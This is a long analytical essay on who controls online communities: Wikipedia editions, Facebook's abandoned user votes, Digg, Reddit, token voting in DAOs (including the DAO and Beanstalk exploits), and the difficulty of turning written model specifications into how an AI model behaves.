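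The split can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition came out of it too and nobody captured it. Kharazian and colleagues interviewed 15 people, including editors of both editions, and compared their written rules:

| | Croatian edition during the capture | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Becoming an administrator | Through ties to the leading group | At first, by staying and editing for a month |
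| Removing an administrator | No written procedure | Written rules and a vote |
| Who votes on administrators | Leaders used extra accounts to rig elections | Accounts at least three months old with enough recent edits |
| Blocking | No adopted policy | Detailed policy limiting when administrators may block |
| Active editors per month since 2016 | 181 | 318 |

Making editors administrators after only a month brought in people with different politics. One editor estimated that liberals and right-wingers were about evenly split, so neither side could take over the rules. Wikimedia Serbia, a local non-profit, also ran outreach that made a quiet takeover harder.

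Two editions are too few to show which difference mattered most. Serbian has more speakers, so its edition would have drawn more editors anyway, and it had nationalist articles of its own. Interviewees were also recalling events after the Croatian group had lost. But the case doesn't fit a simple version of Michels's law, in which growth produces oligarchy. A few people took control of the smaller community, and its leaders had banded together before it developed rules that could restrain them.

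### Do software defaults create permanent rulers?

One Croatian editor compared the administrators to medieval lords and ordinary editors to serfs. Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, thinks most online communities work this way, and calls the pattern "implicit feudalism" in *Admins, mods, and benevolent dictators for life* (2022). The software gives whoever starts a group, and the people they appoint, the power to delete posts and expel members. It usually offers no way to elect leaders, limit their terms or appeal to a jury, so groups are autocratic by default, without anyone having to choose it.

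*Implicit Feudalism* (2021), by Schneider of the University of Colorado Boulder, compares online communities with his mother's garden club. The club has eight pages of bylaws that tell members how to make decisions and settle conflicts, while most online groups have nothing similar. He traces the difference to the early bulletin boards, where a caller was in effect a guest in the operator's home. Later software kept this arrangement, and companies found that they could reward unpaid moderators at little expense by giving them power over a forum. Reddit, for example, ranks moderators by seniority, a system its chief executive attacked as a "landed gentry".

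Wikipedia, with its elected arbitrators and administrators, is an exception. Schneider accepts this, but says such democracy took extensive planning and custom software. The Croatian and Serbian editions support a modest version of his argument. They ran the same software but were governed very differently, so the software's defaults did not decide the outcome. But the defaults left each community to write its own limits on administrators, and the Croatian edition wrote none until after the capture.

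Even on the English Wikipedia, administrators who had won approval once normally never had to seek it again until recall petitions were introduced in 2024. Elections also need protection from abuse, since the leaders of the Croatian edition voted with extra accounts.

Founders sometimes give up power without being forced out. Guido van Rossum, who created the programming language Python, led it for decades as its "benevolent dictator". After he announced in 2018 that he would step down, the community debated options ranging from another dictator to no leaders, and the next year it chose an elected board.

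### Telling expertise from entrenchment

A small group may be in charge because it is good at the work. Someone who has checked sources for ten years will usually judge a disputed edit better than a newcomer. Members also know whom to blame when a named administrator gets it wrong. Stasavage and Schneider argue in *Ancient Democracy For An Online World* that leaders can be accountable without elections. In many early societies, rulers depended on their people for information and labour, and people could move away if a ruler became oppressive, just as volunteers can leave an online community.

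The Croatian case shows how this can fail. Many editors did leave, but that removed opponents and strengthened the group's hold. Some went to the older Serbo-Croatian edition, which one editor described as a home for "refugees", but most Croatian readers didn't know it existed. The administrators kept the name, the articles and an audience of millions, so they didn't need the people who left.

Counting how many edits each person makes can't separate skill from entrenchment, since both produce a few very busy people. Other evidence could:

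- Reviewers from outside the community could judge administrators' reversals without knowing who made them, much as Halfaker and colleagues hid the dates of newcomers' edits. Reversals by skilled administrators should hold up better than other people's.
- Administrators who apply the rules fairly should punish friends and critics alike for the same behaviour.
- In an open community, capable newcomers should win promotion even when they disagree with the current leaders.
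- If the leaders' skill mattered, quality should fall when they go. If they were holding others back, it should improve.

Some anecdotal evidence of the last kind exists, but it is mixed. A former moderator said that r/AccidentalRenaissance got worse after Reddit replaced its moderators. On Croatian Wikipedia, an editor wrote about the country's minority languages after the old group lost power. The editor said that the new administrators welcomed the article and that the previous ones would have made it impossible to write.

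## What does voting by token holders show about member control?

Facebook could set aside its users' votes because it controlled the servers. A decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO, is meant to take that control away from any single owner. Its members vote through a blockchain, a record that many separate computers keep jointly, and a program on the blockchain can carry out the result. Members usually have one vote per governance token, a digital asset that people can buy and sell. They can therefore have real power over the DAO's money and software, but those who hold the most tokens have most of that power.

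*Future of Algorithmic Organization* (Sharma, Potter and colleagues, 2024) compares DAOs to early online communities, especially those that wrote open-source software. At LambdaMOO, a wizard had to turn each successful petition into code. A DAO proposal can contain the code itself, so nobody has to interpret it after the vote.

### From proposal to execution

Many of the largest DAOs run financial services, such as programs for lending or exchanging digital assets. Details differ, but a typical vote has seven steps:

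1. Discussion: a member posts an idea on a forum, and holders take an informal poll.
2. Proposal: someone submits the exact instructions that the program would run, for example to send 100,000 tokens to a certain address. The proposer needs a minimum amount of voting power. Born, Gati and colleagues, in *Who to regulate?*, describe a threshold of 1 per cent of all tokens at Uniswap, an exchange.
3. Delegation: holders can vote themselves or lend their voting power to a delegate while keeping their tokens. They can take it back whenever they like. Many DAOs also require holders to register before they can vote.
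4. Voting: the vote stays open for a fixed period, often several days. The program counts the tokens behind each vote, usually as they stood when voting began.
5. Result: the proposal passes if it wins a majority and meets the turnout quorum.
6. Delay: the program waits, often for a couple of days, so that people who object can sell their tokens or withdraw their money.
7. Execution: anyone can now trigger the program, which carries out the instructions.

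Facebook's votes did not take effect automatically, so even if turnout had passed the quorum, users would have depended on the company to keep its promise. In a DAO with automatic execution, the founders cannot stop a valid result unless the code lets them.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) notes that many DAOs have security councils, small groups that can overturn a vote if they suspect fraud. DAOs also often keep their money in a wallet that several trusted people must sign for, and hold votes on Snapshot, a free service whose results do not take effect automatically. A security council can stop a theft, but members then depend on it not to overturn legitimate votes.

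The program also controls only what is on the blockchain. It can move funds or change the interest rate on a loan, but it can't make a developer fix a website or a company honour a contract.

Voting can also delay urgent repairs, though members sometimes act quickly. In March 2023, the failure of Silicon Valley Bank threatened USDC, a digital dollar of which the lending service MakerDAO held about $3.1 billion. MakerDAO's members approved and enacted emergency limits within 48 hours, according to Born and colleagues.

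### Who votes, and with how many tokens

*On the Centralization of Governance Power in Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* (Pahari, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2026) examines 48 active DAOs with large treasuries on Ethereum, one of the main blockchains, using data from 1 September 2025. In 39 of them, the ten largest holders had more than half of the voting power.

Thirty-six of the DAOs required holders to register their tokens before voting. On average, holders had registered only 21 per cent of outstanding tokens, a total that excludes tokens in the treasury and those that staff or investors have not yet earned. Average turnout in these DAOs therefore could not exceed about a fifth, even if holders voted with every registered token.

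Some holders did not register because they kept their tokens on an exchange or had lent them out for interest. In 14 of the 36 DAOs, exchanges and lending programs held more tokens than voters had registered. This also raises the question of who should vote with a customer's tokens. When Binance, the largest exchange, registered to vote at Uniswap in 2022, a public outcry made it withdraw, and it called the registration a mistake.

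Cong, Rabetti and colleagues (2025), in *Centralized Governance in Decentralized Organizations*, found that DAOs had lower participation and more concentrated voting power than traditional firms. Large voters controlled 76.2 per cent of the voting power in DAO decisions. *Slaying the Dragon* (2025) cites an analysis of 872 DAOs in which, on average, project owners, developers and other insiders could decide votes alone in 7.54 per cent of the organisations.

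At Uniswap, the largest voter in each poll cast 46 per cent of the votes on average between September 2020 and April 2022, according to *Vote Delegation in DeFi Governance* (2025). That was about 7 million votes, which implies a total of roughly 15 million, or 1.5 per cent of the billion tokens Uniswap had created. Turnout was somewhat higher than this, because some of those tokens were not available to voters, and the sample included informal polls. Voting gradually became less concentrated over the period.

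Figures on token ownership can make control look more concentrated than it is. Born and colleagues found that the top 100 holders owned over 80 per cent of the tokens in each of four DAOs in November 2022 and May 2023, but some of these accounts belonged to exchanges holding tokens for many customers. The figures can also make control look less concentrated than it is, because one person can secretly own several accounts, and the researchers could not identify about a third of the top voters.

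Participation is higher in some DAOs. *Democracy for DAOs* (2025) reports an average of about 64 per cent in a group of DAOs on the Internet Computer, another blockchain. This is a share of voting power, so a few large holders could account for much of it. Holders there can set their tokens to copy someone else's votes automatically, which raises participation without requiring them to read the proposals.

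### How five people can outvote 10,000

Suppose 10,000 small holders have 100 tokens each, and five large holders have 400,000 each. The small holders have a million votes in total and the large holders have two million. If every small holder opposes a proposal and all five large holders support it, it passes by two to one, although 99.95 per cent of the members voted against it.

Low turnout gives the large holders even more control. If only 5 per cent of the small holders vote, they cast 50,000 votes, and any one of the large holders can cast eight times as many. A small holder who knows this has little reason to study the proposal.

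One argument for allocating votes by tokens is that large holders lose the most if a bad decision lowers the price. Token voting also prevents people from gaining votes by opening extra accounts, since 400,000 tokens give the same number of votes whether they are in one account or a thousand. This matters on a blockchain, where people don't usually have to prove who they are.

But a large holder may gain from a decision that harms everyone else. *Decentralized Autonomous Organization Governance* describes how such a holder, known as a "whale", can buy more tokens, swing a vote and make a quick private profit at the expense of small holders. People who use a DAO's service without owning its tokens have no vote, so in this respect a DAO resembles a company run by its shareholders more than a platform run by its users.

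### The DAO, Beanstalk and Arbitrum

One of the first DAOs, called The DAO, was an investment fund on Ethereum that raised about $150 million in 2016. Its code let members withdraw their share of the money, but it sent the payment before it reduced the member's balance. In June an attacker wrote a program that requested another payment each time one arrived. The DAO kept paying because the balance had not changed yet, and the attacker moved about a third of the fund into a separate account.

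The code had allowed this without a vote. It also stopped the attacker from spending the money for several weeks, which gave other people time to respond. Ethereum's developers wrote a new version of the blockchain's software that returned the money to investors, and most of the people running the network adopted it in July. Some refused because they thought nobody should be able to rewrite the record, and they continued the old version as Ethereum Classic. The organisation's own rules had failed its investors, and the final decision to fork the whole blockchain and return their money belonged to the people who ran Ethereum's computers.

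Beanstalk, which issued a digital dollar, lost its money through a vote in April 2022. Its rules let a two-thirds majority carry out an emergency proposal immediately, as long as the proposal was at least a day old. An attacker submitted a proposal to take the funds and waited a day. The attacker then used a flash loan, which a borrower must take out and repay within a single blockchain transaction. If the borrower can't repay, the program cancels the whole transaction, so lenders don't ask for security. In one transaction, the attacker:

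- borrowed about $1 billion in digital assets;
- deposited them in Beanstalk to gain more than two-thirds of the votes;
- passed the proposal and collected the funds;
- repaid the loan.

The theft drained $182 million from Beanstalk, according to a CoinDesk headline that Born and colleagues cite. It would have failed if Beanstalk had counted only tokens that people held before voting began, or had delayed carrying out the result of the vote.

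Those safeguards don't stop someone from buying tokens in advance. Pahari and colleagues cite a study of 28 attacks on DAOs. In ten of them, the attacker bought enough tokens to win a vote and take the treasury. Members can sometimes prevent this. At Indexed Finance, one member noticed a malicious proposal and persuaded enough people to vote against it at the last minute.

It can be hard to say whether buying votes is an attack. In July 2024 a group of large holders narrowly won a vote at Compound, a lending service, to put tokens worth about $24 million into a scheme the group had created. Critics called this an attack, but the group had won under Compound's rules. After negotiations, the group agreed to drop the plan.

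In March 2023, token holders in Arbitrum, a network for cheaper Ethereum transactions, began voting on a package that would give its foundation 750 million tokens, then worth about $1 billion. During the vote, it emerged that the foundation had already moved the tokens and sold some of them. The foundation said the vote was meant to ratify decisions it had already made.

More than 70 per cent of the votes went against the package. The foundation then split it into separate proposals and promised not to use the remaining tokens until holders had approved a budget. Holders later rejected a proposal to make the foundation return 700 million of those tokens. The protest gave holders more control over future spending, but their vote could not prevent transfers from a wallet the foundation already controlled.

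### Remedies and their weaknesses

To try to stop people from buying votes, some DAOs make voters lock up their tokens, which is called staking. An attacker who steals from the DAO can't sell the locked tokens before their price falls. In their sample, Pahari and colleagues found no attacks with newly bought tokens on DAOs that used staking.

But locking up tokens led to a different kind of concentration. Curve, an exchange, pays members according to their voting power, and gives the most to people who lock their tokens for four years. Many members prefer to hand their tokens to an intermediary called Convex, which locks them and gives the members tradable tokens in return. The members still receive most of the income, but Convex gets the votes. It controlled 53 per cent of Curve's voting power when Pahari and colleagues wrote. Similar intermediaries controlled 57 per cent at Angle and 65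 per cent at Balancer.

Quadratic voting reduces the advantage of large holders without ignoring how many tokens they have. In its usual form for DAOs, a person's votes equal the square root of their tokens, so 100 tokens give ten votes and 10,000 tokens give 100. The table applies it to the earlier example:

| Voting rule | 10,000 small holders | Five large holders | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote per token | 1,000,000 | 2,000,000 | Large holders |
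| One vote per person | 10,000 | 5 | Small holders |
| Quadratic voting | 100,000 | about 3,160 | Small holders |
| Quadratic voting, after each large holder opens 4,000 accounts | 100,000 | 200,000 | Large holders |

The last row shows the weakness of quadratic voting. A large holder who puts 100 tokens in each of 4,000 accounts gets ten votes from each, or 40,000 in total, instead of the roughly 632 that a single account would give. Quadratic voting therefore needs a way to detect when many accounts belong to the same person, as does a system with one vote per person.

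Proof of personhood is meant to provide this by showing that each account belongs to a different person. One method is to check identity documents. Another is to scan people's eyes, which is done by World, an identity project co-founded by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI. Allen and colleagues consider the existing methods imperfect and note that identity checks conflict with the value blockchain communities place on privacy. A person can also pass the check honestly and then sell their vote.

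Only two of the 48 DAOs that Pahari and colleagues studied verified identity. At Goldfinch, which lets anyone own tokens but checks the identity of voters, holders had registered 0.43 per cent of the tokens. At Nexus Mutual, which checks identity before anyone can own tokens, the figure was 72 per cent. Goldfinch's checks may have discouraged voters, but several DAOs without identity checks also had registration rates below 2 per cent.

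Delegation is a more common answer to low participation. *Unveiling the Impact of Delegated Voting on Decentralized Autonomous Organizations* explains that many DAOs adopted it because they kept missing their quorums. A delegate can spend time on proposals that thousands of small holders would never read, but may collect a lot of power. At Gitcoin, which funds open-source software, the ten largest delegates' share of voting power was 19.5 percentage points higher than that of the ten largest direct voters. Pahari and colleagues found almost no difference between the two groups' shares in about 40 per cent of DAOs with delegation. *Fairness in Token Delegation* (2025) warns that delegates may also disagree with the people they represent.

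A few DAOs elect a council instead. Illuvium and ParagonsDAO each have seven council members, who serve six-month terms and have one vote each, regardless of how many tokens were voted for them. But the election result takes effect only when outgoing members hand over the shared wallet. Arbitrum's code transfers power to the newly elected council without the old members' help.

Optimism, another network built on Ethereum, divided power between two houses. In the Token House, holders and their delegates vote in proportion to their tokens. The Citizens' House was designed to give each member one vote, which they can't sell, and to let members decide on grants for useful work and veto some Token House decisions. This makes it harder for rich holders to control everything, but someone has to decide who counts as a citizen, and the Optimism Foundation had a large part in choosing the first citizens.

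Changing how votes are counted may spread power without increasing participation. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026) cites a comparison in which DAOs that based votes on tokens were more centralised than those that based them on reputation or shares, but participation was low in all of them.

### What token holders decide in AI projects

Several AI projects have governance tokens, but token holders mostly vote on money and how the network runs. Bittensor pays people in its own token for AI work, which it divides into separate markets called subnets. According to Allen and colleagues, its token holders vote on how subnets are governed and how rewards are distributed. Modulus Labs and Giza, which work on proving that an AI model ran correctly, have also explored DAOs. Allen and colleagues found that governance in such projects covered only technical settings, not the models themselves.

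In 2024, holders of the Fetch.ai and SingularityNET tokens also voted to merge their tokens with that of Ocean Protocol, a data marketplace. The vote affected what people owned and how the projects worked together, but it did not decide how any model should answer questions. Votes on rewards can affect that indirectly, because developers have more reason to build whatever pays best.

Botto, an AI art project and one of the 48 DAOs in the study by Pahari and colleagues, comes closer to letting holders shape a model's behaviour. Its software generates images, and token holders vote on which to sell. Their votes also help train the part of the system that chooses later images. However, holders are voting on their taste in pictures, and they have a financial interest in what sells. If token holders voted on a model's rule for medical advice, the rule would affect many people who own no tokens,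 and the option that raises the token's price may not be best for patients.

Inclusive.AI, a project in OpenAI's 2023 grant programme, tried DAO voting on questions about AI with people from underserved groups. It tested how different ways of distributing tokens and counting votes affected the results and whether participants thought them fair. Like the programme's other experiments, it did not bind OpenAI.

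A binding vote on a model's behaviour would also be much harder to execute than a payment. Training a large model takes far more computation than a blockchain can handle, so a developer has to do it elsewhere. Allen and colleagues suggest that the developer could put down a deposit and forfeit it unless it can prove it trained the model as members decided. Methods for proving this are far from ready for the most advanced models, partly because different processors round numbers slightly differently. The same training program may therefore give different results on two machines even when nobody cheats.

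Even a perfect proof would show only that the developer followed the agreed training procedure. If members voted for a model that gives balanced answers about politics, someone would still have to test its answers and judge whether they were balanced.

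## Why did some platforms keep user power while others withdrew it?

Wikipedia's editors have run the encyclopedia for more than twenty years, while Facebook's users lost their votes in less than four. Steinsson, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, argues that the outcome depended on how much users could harm a platform by leaving, and on whether they used that power while they had it. He draws on the histories of Facebook, Wikipedia, Reddit and Digg, a news-sharing site that lost much of its audience after a redesign in 2010.

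He makes three predictions:

1. Platforms respond more to users in their early years.
2. Platforms keep responding to users as they grow if users have secured institutions that protect their power.
3. As platforms become more important to society and the economy, they respond more to businesses and states.

These are tendencies rather than laws. A revolt on a huge platform can succeed, but the odds get worse as the platform grows.

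### Why leaving gets harder

A new social network has little to offer except its members, so the owner needs to keep them. As the network grows, network effects make it hard for users to leave unless they go together. Suppose ten friends all prefer a new network, but each will move only after six of the others have. None of them moves, although all ten would be happier on the new network. The owner knows that users' threats to leave aren't credible and has less reason to listen when they complain.

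Steinsson thinks users can avoid this by getting their power written into institutions while the owner still fears that they will leave. An elected committee, or control over a forum, gives members a way to organise later and gives the owner more to lose by breaking a promise. He compares this with research on how democracies began. Medieval European rulers were more likely to set up representative assemblies when elites could take their wealth elsewhere, and American colonies short of labour extended the vote to attract and keep settlers.

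A large advertiser or a regulator can hurt a platform without first persuading millions of people to act together. When businesses boycotted Facebook over hate speech in 2020, the company quickly widened its bans, though it made exceptions for prominent politicians. Reddit banned r/jailbait, a forum for sexualised pictures of underage girls, less than two weeks after CNN reported on it in September 2011. Users had already been arguing about the forum, and Reddit left similar ones open. But outside pressure was already shaping Reddit's decisions when the site was only about six years old, a stage when, by Steinsson's account, users should have had the most influence.

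### Facebook and the threat from Google+

Facebook backed down several times in its early years when users protested. More than 700,000 users joined protest groups against the news feed in 2006, and Zuckerberg quickly promised better privacy controls. In 2007 users objected to Beacon, a program that showed their friends what they had bought on other websites. Facebook stopped displaying the purchases within a month.

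Facebook retreated only partly in both cases, keeping the news feed and continuing to collect Beacon's data. The protesters had also pressed the websites that took part in Beacon, and one large retailer soon dropped out, so users may not have forced the Beacon reversal alone.

By early 2011 Facebook's main rival, Myspace, was collapsing. Facebook planned to stop people from "untagging" themselves by removing their names from photos that others had labelled. Then, on 28 June, Google launched a competing social network, Google+. The *Facebook Complaint*, which a group of American states filed in a 2020 antitrust case, quotes messages between Facebook's leaders. "For the first time, we have real competition and consumers have real choice", wrote Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer. Another executive recommended postponing any controversial changes "until the direct competitive comparisons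 begin to die down", and Facebook let users keep untagging themselves.

This is the best evidence for Steinsson's argument, because an executive gave competition as the reason to delay a change that users would dislike. But the states chose these messages to support their case, and executives may have given different reasons elsewhere.

By early 2012 Facebook could see that Google+ was struggling. Its researchers found that people who used Google+ were enthusiastic but had trouble persuading their friends to join, partly because so many of them were on Facebook. Facebook went public in May, overrode its users' second vote in June, and abolished voting in December. The timing fits the theory, but the votes don't come up in any of the messages about Google+, and Facebook attributed the change to its growth and its new regulators.

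Facebook's leaders also worried about competition in 2012. According to the *Facebook Complaint*, Zuckerberg wrote in February that it was "really scary" to be so far behind Instagram, which Facebook agreed to buy in April. In January 2013, a month after the votes ended, the company's head of growth described messaging apps that might turn into social networks as "the biggest competitive threat we face as a business". A general fear of rivals was therefore not enough to keep the votes. Steinsson's explanation still works if it depends on whether unhappy users have an equivalent service to join, because a photo or messaging app was not yet a replacement for Facebook.

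### Digg overrides its leading users

On Digg, which Kevin Rose founded in 2004, members submitted links and voted them up or down, and the ranking gave extra weight to members whose links had often been popular. For years the company gave way when its members protested. In 2007 it deleted posts containing a code that helped people copy HD-DVD films, after a legal threat from the code's owner. Members kept posting the code, and Digg let it stay despite the risk of a lawsuit. Others accused Digg's leading members of rigging votes and taking payment. When the company later reduced those members' influence, it began holding weekly meetings to hear complaints.

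On 25 August 2010 Digg launched version 4, a redesign that let publishers post their articles automatically. It also removed the "bury" button for voting links down, as Computerworld's *Has Digg Dug Its Own Grave* reported. Leading members had tested the new version and strongly criticised it. Digg released it anyway, apparently because its managers wanted to make the company profitable before selling it.

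A few large publishers soon dominated the front page. Members protested by filling it with links to Reddit, which gained 9,000 new users in a day, according to The Next Web's *Digg Sends Reddit 250,000 Hits And 9,000 New Users In A Day* (2010). Rose promised some changes within days, but Digg did not go back to the old version.

Hitwise, a company that measured web traffic, found that visits to Digg fell by 26 per cent in the United States and 34 per cent in Britain over the next few weeks. Reddit's British traffic rose by only 2.6 per cent over the same period, although Steinsson describes a mass move there. The Next Web's *Digg’s traffic is collapsing at home and abroad* (2010) concluded that people had simply stopped visiting Digg. Chacksfield's *UK Digg traffic 'down 34%' after redesign* quoted Hitwise's research director as saying that many of the best-known members had publicly switched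 to Reddit. These members may have moved at once, while most readers gradually stopped visiting Digg.

Over a longer period Reddit gained. MarTech's *Reddit On The Rise While The Decline Of Digg Continues* reported that the number of visitors Reddit sent to 12 publishers rose by 360 per cent between 2009 and 2011, while Digg's fell to 14 per cent of its earlier level. But Digg was already losing traffic before the redesign, and version 4 probably sped up the decline. TechRadar's *Whatever happened to Digg?* also attributes the decline to Facebook's Like button, which competed with Digg's own button on other websites, and to a change in Google's search ranking. Investors had put $45 million into Digg, but its brand, website and technology sold for a reported $500,000 in July 2012, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Digg sold for $500,000, making MySpace, Friendster deals look good*.

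Digg's managers ignored their most valuable members even though those members had somewhere else to go. This contradicts the prediction that vulnerable platforms listen to users, but it supports the reasoning behind that prediction, because ignoring users badly hurt Digg. The case also points to survivorship bias. Platforms that make this mistake tend to disappear, so studies of survivors will mostly find companies that listened when they were young.

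The same network effects later made it hard for Digg to attract users from other platforms. Rose and a co-founder of Reddit, Alexis Ohanian, bought Digg back and opened a new version to the public in January 2026, then closed it two months later. Its chief executive, Justin Mezzell, said the company had underestimated people's loyalty to communities elsewhere. "Getting them to move and bring their people with them is something else entirely", he wrote, according to PC Gamer's *Digg, which just relaunched in January, lays off staff and shuts down* (2026). He also blamed automated accounts, which had made the site's votes impossible to trust.

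### Five arrangements compared

Steinsson does not discuss LambdaMOO or DAOs. Adding them gives his theory a harder test:

| | What users could withhold | Could they leave or fork? | Who could repeal the arrangement? | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LambdaMOO | Their company, building and volunteer arbitration | They could join similar worlds, but the one they had built stayed on its owner's machine | The wizards | The wizards took back the final say in 1996 |
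| Facebook | Posts and attention, which mattered only if many people stopped together | They could leave, but without their friends; no fork | Facebook, if turnout stayed below 30 per cent | Facebook ended voting in 2012 |
| Wikipedia | Writing, checking and removing vandalism | They could copy all the text, but a fork now would struggle to attract readers | Editors for most of their own rules, though the Foundation can overrule them | Editors kept most of their power |
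| Reddit | Unpaid moderation and, until 2024, public access to their forums | They could start again elsewhere, but without the forum's name or members | Reddit | Moderators still run their forums but lost the power to close most of them |
| DAOs | Money, by selling tokens or withdrawing deposits | They could often do both, if the code was open | Token holders, and in some DAOs a security council | Holders kept their votes, but the largest hold most of the power |

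LambdaMOO fits the theory worst. It was young and small when its players won the right to vote, and they had detailed institutions, but the wizards took power back even though the platform never dominated a market. Players had little leverage over Curtis, because he earned nothing from their presence and his colleagues were tired of governing them. A platform's youth therefore helps users keep power only if the owner wants the platform to grow.

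Reddit's moderators had more to withhold, but they could close forums only through a software setting that the company could change. By contrast, no setting can prevent Wikipedia's editors from stopping work, and a DAO's founders can't cancel a valid vote unless the DAO's code allows it.

### Other explanations

Non-profit ownership is another possible explanation, but it doesn't fully account for the difference. The Wikimedia Foundation can more easily leave editors in charge because it has no shareholders who expect a return, yet it has still overruled them. The wizards of LambdaMOO took power back without a commercial reason to do so. Steinsson also argues that non-profit status can result from user power. The Spanish editors who left in 2002 helped commit Wikipedia to being a non-profit, and he cites OpenAI as an organisation that later moved away from non-profit status.

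Gowder puts more weight on design, such as Facebook's bundled ballots and unrealistic quorum. Design affects whether people can use their power well, but it doesn't necessarily stop the owner from taking that power away. LambdaMOO's players voted on separate petitions after open debate, with no turnout quorum, and still lost the final say.

The owner also chooses the design, often for its own reasons. Steinsson suspects that Facebook held votes to learn about complaints before they became revolts. He compares them to elections in authoritarian states, through which rulers learn about discontent and appear accountable. He infers this from how Facebook designed the votes, not from internal messages about their purpose.

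A platform's size matters most when its users' only power is a vote. Facebook's voters could not stop a change in 2012, but Reddit's moderators could disrupt their site for days. Steinsson instead measures dominance, meaning how much people depend on one platform rather than its competitors. Digg once drew around 40 million visitors a month, according to Reuters' *Digg cuts jobs after facing AI bot surge* (2026), but it was never dominant because Reddit offered much the same service.

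Commercial motives are harder to separate from dominance. Facebook and Reddit both overrode their users around the time they went public or were preparing to. In an open letter quoted in Search Engine Land's *Digg v4*, Ohanian, then a rival, blamed Digg's redesign on Rose's decision to take venture capital. An owner who needs revenue may want to override users, but whether the owner can do so without serious harm to the business depends on what users can withhold. As a successful company matures, it usually faces more pressure for profit and less danger of losing its users, so either change could explain why it stops listening to them.

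### Lessons from shared fisheries and forests

The political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied how communities share resources such as fisheries, forests and irrigation water without using them up. She listed conditions that the successful ones tended to meet. Gowder applies several of them to platforms:

- Most people affected by the rules can take part in changing them.
- The people who monitor users and the state of the resource are users themselves or answer to them.
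- Users can settle disputes quickly, cheaply and locally.
- The government recognises users' right to make their own rules.
- Smaller groups govern within larger ones when the resource is part of a bigger system.

Wikipedia comes closest to meeting all of these conditions. Its editors change the rules, watch each other's edits and take most disputes to a talk page first, and each language edition governs itself within a wider movement. Facebook met hardly any of them. Gowder gives the example of the Philippines, where many of Facebook's content moderators worked in 2014. They worked for a subcontractor and had no way to tell headquarters what they knew about local politics. Two years later, Rodrigo Duterte used Facebook to threaten his opponents, which apparently surprised the company.

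LambdaMOO met most of the conditions too, but its players lost the right to make rules that the wizards had to follow. Gowder therefore extends the condition about recognition, so that companies as well as governments must respect what users decide. This is a large change. A village that shares a lake may have to worry about the state, but a platform's owner can rewrite the rules, expel the users or shut the platform down.

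Ostrom's conditions also fit platforms badly because most online content does not run out. Reading an article leaves it intact for the next reader, whereas catching fish leaves fewer for others. Her work applies better to the things on platforms that do run short, such as LambdaMOO's disk space or the time of volunteers who check edits. Finally, many of the people a platform affects do not use it. A rumour on Facebook may lead a mob to threaten someone who has no account, so a community of users could meet all of Ostrom's conditions and still ignore the victim.

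### How far the theory reaches

Steinsson chose his four platforms because they were important, varied and little studied, so they aren't a random sample. He also judged for himself how dominant each platform was and how much it conceded. Four case histories can make an explanation plausible without showing how often it holds.

The prediction about institutions is hard to test because a defender can explain either outcome by saying that users of a large platform did or didn't secure their power early. Facebook's users had a written right to vote before the company had a billion members, but it didn't protect their power. A fair test would require deciding which institutions count as secure before anyone knows whether they lasted, for example by asking whether the owner could repeal them alone.

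He dates the Reddit blackout over Aimee Knight to 2017, but it happened in March 2021, when the site was much larger. The later date makes it a better example of moderators using established powers on a mature platform. The blackout also supports his point that revolts work best when the demand is simple.

He limits the theory to platforms that operate in democracies and want to grow, and says it may hold only where users supply content for free. These limits exclude many small forums and probably most DAOs, whose members supply money. They also leave open whether the theory covers AI models, whose users mostly come for what the model produces rather than for each other.

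## How does governing a model's behaviour differ from governing a platform?

Like platform owners, the companies that control the most widely used AI models are private, affect people all over the world, and know far more than outsiders about how their systems behave. Gowder wants to make platforms "accountable to the entire world", which would be as hard to do with ChatGPT as with Facebook. He quotes the philosopher John Dewey's remark about industrial democracy that "there is too much public", meaning that there are too many scattered groups for one majority to speak for them all.

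These similarities make the platform experiments relevant to AI, but there are also seven important differences. Some rule out a method of governing, while others only change how a method would have to work.

### From a written rule to a model's answers

When Reddit bans a kind of post, a moderator or a filter removes visible posts. A model specification works mainly through training, which changes how a model tends to answer, and training can fail to teach the model the rule.

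Suppose a public panel adopts this rule for an AI assistant, and the developer promises to implement it: "If a user mentions a possible sign of a medical emergency, the assistant should point it out, even if the user asked about something else." A user then asks for help with an e-mail telling their boss that they will be late because they have been wheezing all night and their inhaler isn't working. Under the rule, the assistant should write the e-mail and also urge the user to get medical help at once.

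The first problem is the wording, because almost any headache is a "possible sign" of an emergency. A similar rule in OpenAI's Model Spec told the assistant to try to prevent imminent harm, but also to give a disclaimer and only generic advice. *SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman et al., 2025) used language models to judge whether answers followed this rule. The judges marked some answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR, which could have saved a life. Ahmed and colleagues blamed the rule's imprecise wording and the judges' narrow reading of it.

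Rules can also conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, generated over 300,000 requests in which two values conflicted. In one, a user asked for a paragraph, with no caveats, promising a company's board that moving to the cloud would definitely halve its IT costs. Twelve models' answers differed substantially from one another on more than 70,000 of the requests.

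The researchers then had three AI judges check five OpenAI models against OpenAI's own specification. The judges found problems with all five models' answers to 1.1 per cent of a random sample of requests. The figure rose to 5.1 per cent in a sample of requests on which OpenAI's models had disagreed strongly. These requests were deliberately difficult, so the rates don't describe everyday use. Any two judges agreed only about 70 per cent of the time, which suggests that the specification was unclear, although the judges may also have made mistakes.

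Next, the developer turns the panel's rule into example conversations for training. If most of the examples with warnings mention chest pain, the model may learn to warn about chest pain but not about the failing inhaler. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) showed that the same examples can teach different lessons. They first trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences by affordability, and another copy on documents that explained them by pro-American values. They then trained both copies on identical statements of those preferences. The first copy went on to prefer cheaper art and transport, and the second to take more pro-American political positions. This was a toy experiment, but it suggests that the panel should record its reasons as well as its rule.

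The developer then tests the model. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes OpenAI's main public test, which has 596 prompts covering 225 points in the Model Spec, or fewer than three per point on average. Three prompts might show that a model warns about chest pain without showing whether it warns about asthma. The six models tested complied on 72 to 89 per cent of the prompts. Guo and Wolfe warn against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because the prompts are not weighted by importance or by how often the situations arise.

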